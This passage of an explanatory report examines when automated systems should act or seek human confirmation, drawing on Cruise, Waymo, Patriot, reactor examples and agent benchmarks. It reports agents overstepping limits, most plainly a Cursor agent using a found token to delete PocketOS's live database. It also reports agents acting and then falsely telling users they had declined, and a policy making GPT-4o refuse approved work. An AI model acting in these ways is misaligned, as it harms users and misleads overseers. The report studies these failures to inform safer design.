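The software then had to determine where the impact had occurred from the last positions it had recorded. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic, after a side impact.

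The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map of the lane's edge led the software to reject that position. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved forward again and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never recognised that she was there.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault in the car, entered a degraded state and stopped. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block. Fortune (2024) reported that she was trapped under the car and severely injured, and Carrier Management (2024) confirms that she survived.

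The car moved a second time because its software misjudged where the woman was and did not allow for the possibility that it was wrong. Uncertainty about what the car had hit did not cause the movement, since the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing its response.

Even a small chance that someone is under the car matters. Suppose staying in the lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing another crash, and that crash would be as harmful as dragging a person. Moving is then justified only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. Just after hitting a possible pedestrian, a car could hardly establish that the chance is that low. Staying still for a few seconds would also have kept the option of moving later.

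It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have, while Koopman stresses Exponent's calculation that braking at the moment she landed in the lane would have avoided contact. They agree more closely about the car's second movement. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have investigated before driving on, and Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff. Exponent relied on information from Cruise, and Koopman worked from the published reports, so their accounts are not independent.

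Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was in these circumstances, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). But staying put is not always right. Koopman notes that Cruise cars had previously obstructed emergency crews, and robotaxis that stop to await confirmation can block traffic, as the next section describes. In this case, a short wait might have been enough, because the remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and saw that it was already pulling over.

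## Asking a person to confirm

The Cruise car tried to pull over without asking its remote staff. A designer can instead make a system ask a person before it acts. That person is another test, with an error rate and a delay like any sensor's, and can answer a limited number of questions an hour.

### What a person adds

Suppose that after one alarm the reactor's controller asks an operator whether there is a real runaway, and the operator takes a minute to answer. The operator can check things the controller can't, such as a log showing that a technician is working on the sensor. They say yes in 95% of real runaways and in 5% of false alarms. A yes has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises the probability of a runaway from 9% to about 65%, while a no lowers it to about 0.5%. If a shutdown loses one batch, the action threshold is 5%, so the controller should shut the reactor down after a yes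 and keep it running after a no.

Another operator sees only the controller's alarm and confirms 98% of alarms, real or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 9% whatever the operator says. The table compares the choices when the delay hazard is 10% a minute and the controller follows the answer it gets.

| Choice after one alarm | Expected cost (in batches) |
|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0.91 |
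| Take a second reading, with independent errors | 0.20 |
| Take a second reading, when a lasting fault causes half of false alarms | 0.65 |
| Ask an operator who has other information | 0.29 |
| Ask an operator who sees only the alarm | 1.09 |

The first operator is less accurate than a second independent reading but much more useful when the sensor has a lasting fault, because the operator can find the damaged cable. Asking the second operator is worse than not asking.

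Having other information doesn't help if the operator ignores it. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine even after a warning not to. It cites an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. If the first operator agreed with the alarm 30% of the time regardless of the other information, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of about 3 instead of 19 and raise the probability of a runaway only to 22%.

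### When many systems ask at once

A person who supports several systems may be busy when a question arrives. In the simplest model of a queue, one person answers questions in order, the questions arrive at random at a steady average rate, and most answers are quick but a few take much longer. Then:

average time to an answer = average time per question / (1 − load)

The load is the share of the person's time that the questions take up. If each takes 30 seconds on average, one person can answer at most 120 an hour. The last two columns of the table show the model's results for the operator with other information, again with a hazard of 10% a minute.

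| Load | Questions per hour | Average time to an answer | Chance that a real runaway bursts the vessel first | Expected cost of asking (in batches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 1 minute | 10% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 96 | 2.5 minutes | 21% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 108 | 5 minutes | 35% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 114 | 10 minutes | 51% | 0.97 |

From the second-to-last row to the last, adding six questions an hour doubles the average time. At 95% load, the controller would do better to shut down at once, at an expected cost of 0.91, than to ask the operator, even though the operator's answers are as good as before.

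Sharing the work among several people shortens these delays considerably. Suppose ten people support 1,000 cars, and each car asks one question an hour at a random time. The load is 83%, but the average time to an answer is only about 39 seconds, because one of the ten is often free. This figure depends on the cars' questions being independent of each other. If one event makes all 1,000 cars ask at once, the average time to an answer is about 25 minutes, and the last car waits 50 minutes.

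### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the robotaxi company's account of what followed. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the car should proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

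Waymo temporarily suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It then began updating the whole fleet to give cars information about regional outages and let them cross dark junctions more decisively.

A single dark signal might mean the car's camera is faulty, but an outage across the district makes it far more likely that the signal really is off. One person could have confirmed the outage for every car instead of answering almost the same question for each. A remote worker could still help a car at a junction where something else was unusual, such as a police officer directing traffic.

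Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and that tow-truck operators spent hours removing stopped cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars. Missy Cummings, a former US road-safety adviser, said Waymo should have expected the problem because California often loses power. Koopman worried that an earthquake would produce the same result.

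Experts told Axios that they suspected a loss of mobile phone service had cut cars off from the remote staff. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections. It also doesn't say how many cars asked, how many people were answering or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't calculate whether the queue alone explains the delays.

Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests a third possibility, that robotaxi companies may be poor at deciding which requests to answer first. Some of the stopped Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars before the rest could move. Answering requests in order of arrival could then waste effort on cars with nowhere to go. Smith presents this as speculation, but he argues more firmly that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe state.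 This means that a system that asks a person to confirm also needs a safe place to wait for the answer.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows what can go wrong when people have very little time and the same information as the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three people. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first incident, on 22 March.

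The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the aircraft's descent met those criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

A symbol on the crew's radar screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery had sent the aircraft an automatic "friend or foe" query and received no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without alerting the pilot or navigator. But the computer had already used the missing reply as one of its criteria, so the crew could not count it as separate evidence.

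A missing reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war and in many training exercises. Missiles never reply, so if 1% of friendly aircraft also fail to reply, silence has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of a missile. If 20% fail, the ratio is only 5.

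The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so headquarters could not give the crew a full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, the training focused on general types of threat and not on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board explained that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic procedure. But in 30 days, the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified 1 flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have given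 about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

The inquiry found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved two lives. But if the Tornado had really been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, repairing the identification system, and improving information sharing between batteries. Without the last two changes, an operator with more control would still have had little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

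Several human sources can also agree and be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, Ramos's snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two fellow soldiers. Ramos still argues that people should make the lethal decisions in close combat, because these depend on judging intent and context, which he thinks AI can't do. He would use AI to combine sensor data and point out contradictions. His case supports that use of AI more directly than it supports human judgement, because he lacked a reason to doubt his sources.

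### What US policy requires for weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

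Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons that operate under human supervision, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical attacks or attacks by many missiles at once. So when delay is most dangerous, the directive allows weapons to act without a supervisor's approval of each action, as long as the supervisor can intervene.

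Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping an ambiguous phrase from the 2012 version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. A War on the Rocks article argues that people exercise their judgement when they authorise force before deploying a weapon. On that view, human judgement over a Patriot includes choosing its classification criteria. Narrower criteria might have prevented the Tornado from appearing as a missile.

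In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. The department does not appear to have published an update by early October, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

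Other military guidance has already changed. The US military revised a targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, whereas now a person starts it. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

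### How people approve software agents' actions

Language-model agents can request approval far more often than weapons do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default requires its user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

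The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, and to seek approval or confirmation in only 11%. These figures don't show whether it asked at the right moments, which researchers test with the benchmarks in the next section.

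In a separate sample of about a million actions by customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). Even if each action had only an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the actions. For the customers' agents, Anthropic could examine only individual actions, so it could have missed harm that builds up over a series of reversible steps. It often couldn't tell real actions from tests. Its estimate that 73% of actions had some human involvement is probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

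Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure alone can't prove that users are inattentive, since a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. A company could measure attention by occasionally including harmful requests, which the software would block even if the user accepted them, and counting how many users approve.

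In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, compared with 8.5% for the first step alone. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first step alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

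In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer one, and a person becomes involved after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Cursor, another maker of programming tools, says that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that users are interrupted in about 7% of chats. Both companies are reporting on their own products.

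### Reserving confirmation for a few actions

The main reason to confirm every irreversible action is that nobody can correct it afterwards. Monitoring works well for a file that a user can restore, but interrupting an agent after it has sent an email is too late. The number of questions would also probably be manageable, since at the 0.8% rate only about eight in 1,000 actions would be irreversible. Confirming all 1,000 at 30 seconds each would take a person more than eight hours. Confirming only the eight would take four minutes, or 80 minutes at ten minutes each.

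Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the reactor calculation supports its point, because a person who approves almost everything adds delay without adding evidence. That person may also be blamed when something goes wrong. The Financial Times column cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for someone held responsible for a failure in a system they had little control over.

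This objection is strong when a person must approve every action, but much weaker when they must approve only a few irreversible ones. Even then, confirmation is useful only if the person can learn something the system doesn't know and can answer before the harm occurs. Neither condition held for the Patriot crew. A list of irreversible actions can also be incomplete, so asking for confirmation of listed actions can't replace monitoring.

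The request should describe the consequences of the action, because a tired user can judge little from "Allow this command?" The reactor's controller could report that a shutdown would ruin the vessel, that one temperature sensor has given an alarm and that the pressure is normal. The request should also include the deadline for an answer and what the controller will do if no one responds, which in this case is to keep the reactor running.

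## How language-model agents decide that they know enough

A language-model agent usually has no preset threshold for acting, unlike the reactor's controller, which shuts the reactor down when a calculated probability passes a number its designers chose. The agent reads the task and the results of its earlier tool calls, then generates another lookup, an action or a final answer. Its training, its instructions and the software around it affect how much evidence it collects before acting or answering. Developers can't get a reliable threshold by asking the agent for its confidence, because agents tend to overestimate their own success.

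*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes an explicit rule but reports no tests of it. The agent would compare the available ways of improving its evidence, such as asking a question or running an experiment, and choose the one whose expected benefit to the decision most outweighs the time and resources it takes. If no check were worth the time and resources, the agent would act. The testing thresholds for the reactor are based on the same comparison. The rule can rank only the checks that the software offers, so it would never select an experiment for an agent that can't run one.

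### How scoring sets a hidden threshold

Many tests of agents give one point for a completed task and nothing otherwise. An agent that guesses with a 10% chance of success has an expected score of 0.1 points, while one that stops to ask may get none. This scoring therefore favors acting whenever the chance of success is above zero. If a wrong action lost w points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of success was above w / (1 + w). To discourage an agent from acting when its chance of success is below 90%, the test would have to deduct nine points for each wrong action.

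Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the resulting tendency to proceed *compliance bias*. They cite an earlier finding that graders of web agents gave the same score of zero to an agent that declined a task and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. They also argue that training on human ratings adds to the bias because raters prefer confident answers. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments did not vary the training.

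### Acting before the evidence is complete

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents establish the facts they need before they act. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 simulated cases in six fields, including finance, health care and customer service. They tested five models, each with two sets of agent software.

In one example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. The agent has to find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate, and check the amount and the refund conditions. A program with a list of the facts required for each action checks the record of the agent's tool calls to see whether the agent obtained every fact, about the right charge, before issuing the refund. An agent that looks up one charge and refunds another fails, even if the amounts match and the customer was owed the money. Members of the research team audited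 300 of the program's verdicts and disagreed with five.

The table shows results for each model running with the software it is usually paired with. The second column covers cases where the agent only had to judge a described action. The other columns cover cases that called for exactly one action.

| Model | Correct when judging a described action | Correct when acting | Attempts made before the evidence was complete | Success when the evidence was complete |
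|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 60% | 39% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 53% | 46% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 61% | 39% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92% | 59% | 37% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98% | 32% | 67% | 98% |

Across all ten pairings, between 37% and 67% of attempts came too early. Once the agents had all the evidence, they seldom failed at the action itself, succeeding at least 93% of the time in nine pairings and 83% in the tenth. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than the two in the table.

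The gap between judging and acting remains even when the cases are the same. Lin and colleagues gave three pairings the same 100 cases to judge and to act on, and the pairings judged 95% to 99% correctly but completed only 28% to 52%. In another comparison, both forms of the task included the proposed action, so the agent only had to gather evidence and decide. The gap then shrank to about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. An agent might do better if it wrote down the exact action it intended before looking for evidence, but the experiment did not test this directly.

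SafeActBench applies full validation, because the agent must establish every fact on the list and is not penalized for time if it finishes within ten minutes. That standard is sensible when a lookup costs almost nothing. If a wrong refund loses $50 and a conclusive lookup costs one cent, the lookup is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.02% chance of revealing a reason not to pay.

Agents also gave up too early, stopping before they finished investigating in 22% to 63% of the cases where they should have investigated and then done nothing. Changing the software could reduce one error but increase the other. With one set of software, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of single-action cases and failed to act in 1%. With the other, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%, and its overall success hardly changed.

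### When a decisive record is missing

An agent that refunds a customer too early may still be right by luck. Lin and colleagues tested what agents do when the support for an action is absent by making one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases. Three pairings still acted in 66 of 129 runs, or about half. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record, but the researchers could not establish that every agent had seen that the record was missing before it acted.

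Contrary evidence reduced action more than missing evidence did. The share of runs in which the agent acted fell by 55 to 70 percentage points when the researchers changed a record to rule the action out, and by 37 to 45 points when the record was missing. A missing record can also be evidence, as with the Tornado's missing reply to the Patriot battery, but even when it isn't, the agent lacks the support it needed to act.

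In another version, the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The agents acted in only 22 of 129 runs. The claim may have drawn their attention to the missing record, but the experiment does not show why they became more cautious.

Neither a general statement of urgency nor a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had a clear effect on any of the three pairings. With about 43 cases per pairing, the test could have missed a moderate effect. Waiting also had no bad consequences for the agent, so the urgency existed only in the wording. The next section examines a different kind of pressure, that of an opponent who may strike first, in simulated nuclear crises.

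### Recognising when not to act

A test that rewards only caution would favour an agent that refuses everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one task and decline or ask in the other. For example, an agent has to confirm that a file is the approved 2024 version of a draft law before writing a briefing on it. In the paired task, where it should decline or ask, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

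An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The average for 17 models was 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they made different mistakes. Gemini acted correctly in 91% of the tasks that called for action and held back in 65% of those that did not, while Claude acted correctly in 77% and held back in 79%.

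The models did worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, handling 28% of those pairs correctly. They did best, at 67%, when they lacked a tool for the job. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received that output and proceeded anyway.

The threshold formula implies that an agent should need stronger evidence before changing something than before writing a report. The models showed no such difference. They correctly held back in 59% of tasks that involved a change, such as deleting a file, and in 62% of tasks that asked only for information.

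In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back, it acted anyway and then told the user it had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before identifying a contradiction in the instructions for rebooking it. Three attempted a transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. A user who read only the final message after such a run could believe nothing had happened, so developers also need to check the record of tool calls.

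Language models generated the tasks, and GPT-5.4 judged the agents' final messages. Three people reviewed 100 of the pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. Each task ran only once per model, so small differences between models mean little.

### Edits that nobody needs

Programming agents often receive reports of bugs that have already been fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 such reports, where the right response was to leave the code alone. Agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases. Some never tried to reproduce the bug, and others found that it was already fixed but changed the code anyway. More reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 62% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 66% at its highest.

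The wording of the task mattered much more. The researchers also tested the agents on 150 faulty fixes that still needed work.

| Instruction | Correctly left fixed code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same, GPT-5.4 mini | Wrongly left a faulty fix alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The same, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
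| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Permission to do nothing prevented many needless edits, but it also led agents to leave more broken code unfixed. With either the first or the last instruction, both models left faulty fixes alone at least as often as correct ones, so an agent's decision to do nothing was almost no evidence that the code was correct. The better instruction changed how readily agents edited code without improving their ability to tell correct code from faulty code. The comparison is rough because the faulty fixes came from a weaker model's failed attempts and probably involved harder bugs.

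According to Gloaguen and colleagues, agents tend to edit because nearly every task in their training requires a change. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that training can alter this kind of judgement. They removed three to five necessary pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about information that was actually missing.

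Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked and found only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59%, but only 36% of its questions concerned a real gap.

The steep fall is partly due to the design, since an agent must find every gap to solve a task. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, close to the observed 39%. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with rewards for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. The smaller model asked better questions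 and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

### Searching on after the evidence is clear

Agents can also keep gathering evidence after they should have stopped. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer in at most eight actions, with a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. On a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the agent whether each result was useful.

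The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models each answered at most 7% of questions. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions, though it had chosen to answer only one of them.

Wald's test shows why a run of useless results should count as strong evidence that a tool is broken. Suppose a working tool gives a useless result 30% of the time and a broken one always does. One useless result then favours a broken tool by a likelihood ratio of about 3, and five in a row favour it by about 400 if a working tool's results are independent.

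Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of telling the agents when to stop. When the smaller models were told they had a limit of eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth. When the limit was 16, they answered on the sixteenth and were right no more often. Writing the stopping rule into the instructions worked only partly, and showing smaller models a running count of useless results did not make them stop more reliably.

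The researchers then built the rule into the software, which forced the agent to answer after it had judged five consecutive results useless. Averaged over six patterns of tool failure, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the rates of four open models rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, which already based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, gained only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

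Telling the open models the limit raised their success about as much as the enforced rule did, and much more for one model. The enforced rule's main advantage is that doubling the limit does not delay the answer. That matters little when searches are free, but an agent that always uses its full allowance is a poor choice when delay does harm.

The count of five worked for tools that recovered after at most three failures, but an agent following the rule can give up just before a slower tool recovers. Forcing an answer is also reasonable only when a wrong answer does little damage. For an irreversible action, a designer could use the same count to make the agent stop searching and hand the decision to a person.

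### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, under the handle lifeof_jer.

The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use to test changes away from the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, it ran into a credential that did not match. Instead of asking, it searched for a solution and found an access token in an unrelated file. With the token, it ordered Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, to delete a storage volume that contained the live data.

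According to the part of Crane's post that Readwise reproduces, PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation or restrict the token to one environment. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which Railway kept inside the volume. The newest backup that Crane could recover was three months old.

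When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Particle News reported that the agent also admitted guessing instead of verifying and breaking an explicit rule against destructive actions without approval. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about the details because some of them came from the chatbot. A model writes such a confession afterward, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

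The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and rental companies had to reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Crane and Railway later said that the data had been restored, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware quoted Railway as saying that customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it on Railway's website, but not if a program sent the same command. Railway has since made both kinds of deletion reversible for 48 hours.

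Because deletion took effect without a delay, people as well as agents could delete data by mistake and have no time to undo it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to repair a database. The customer described the mistake in a request for help, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

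### Too little evidence and no authority

The PocketOS agent had too little evidence to delete the volume, because it had not established what the volume contained. It also had no authority, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and PocketOS had made the token for other work. Checking the volume would not have given it that authority. If the volume had held only test data, deleting it might have done little harm but would still have gone beyond the task. Approval alone would not have been enough either, because even if Crane had approved the deletion of a test volume, the agent could have deleted the live one by mistake.

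However strong its evidence, an autonomous system still needs permission to act. A reactor controller that is 99.9% sure of a runaway is allowed to shut the reactor down because the owner has authorised it. It must not empty the vessel into a river, even if it is sure this would prevent an explosion, unless someone with the right to decide has allowed it.

The task was a routine test, so the agent didn't need to hurry. Suppose waiting for Crane's answer would have cost $50 in lost time, and deleting live data would have cost $50,000. Asking Crane would then have been worthwhile if the chance that the volume held live data was above 0.1%.

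Railway's 48-hour delay lets people undo a mistaken deletion if they notice it in time, and it does not rely on the agent's judgement. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion.

### Written guidance and enforced checks

AI developers give their models general guidance about irreversible actions. In its constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because it considers that the moment when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to favour actions that have few side effects and are easy to reverse, and to keep users informed about those effects.

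This guidance depends on the model recognising when an action is destructive, and the AgentAbstain results suggest that models do not reliably become more careful when an action changes something. The PocketOS agent ran on a Claude model, but we cannot tell from one incident how often the guidance works.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian instead attach requirements to each tool and let separate software enforce them before the tool runs. The software looks for three kinds of gap:

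- If a required detail is missing, such as which employee should receive a bonus, the agent asks for that detail.
- If the agent cannot confirm the state of a system, it makes one limited check, then either continues or hands the task to a person.
- If the action creates a commitment or has a large effect, the agent needs explicit approval for that action. A second model, which cannot see the agent's reasoning, judges whether the user has given it.

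The study tested seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. In 120 of them, the agent should have paused. In the other 24, it had everything it needed, including permission. The table shows four of the models. In each cell, the first figure is the share of hazardous tasks in which the agent or the software blocked the action, and the second is the share of authorised tasks completed.

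| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Written instructions made GPT-4o refuse almost everything, including actions that the user had clearly approved. The enforced checks blocked a larger number of hazardous actions for every model. For every model except Llama, they also let through more authorised actions than the model completed without a policy. The limited check repeated a query up to five times at half-second intervals, so it added at most about 2.5 seconds before the agent continued or handed over. The experiment measured all three checks together, so it does not show how much the limited check contributed.

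There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the second figure by about 4 points. The mix of tasks also differs from ordinary use, where most requests are probably harmless. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were hazardous, software with GPT-4o's results would block 9 of them along with about 83 authorised requests, so roughly nine in ten blocks would be false alarms. That many false alarms could cause approval fatigue.

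Someone also has to write the requirements. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian expect this to be manageable for a small set of tools, but a company with hundreds of them would need experts to decide what each one requires. An agent may also bypass the tools that have requirements. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the volume by sending a general web command with the token it had found, so a check attached only to a dedicated deletion tool would not have run.

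## Time pressure between opposing systems

An opponent can react to a system's plans, whereas a reactor heats up at the same rate whatever its controller is about to do. If one side prepares to act quickly, the other has less time and more reason to act first, so two sides can create a deadline that neither would face alone.

### How fear of attack feeds on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether small initial probabilities of nuclear attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. He gave the example of a homeowner with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

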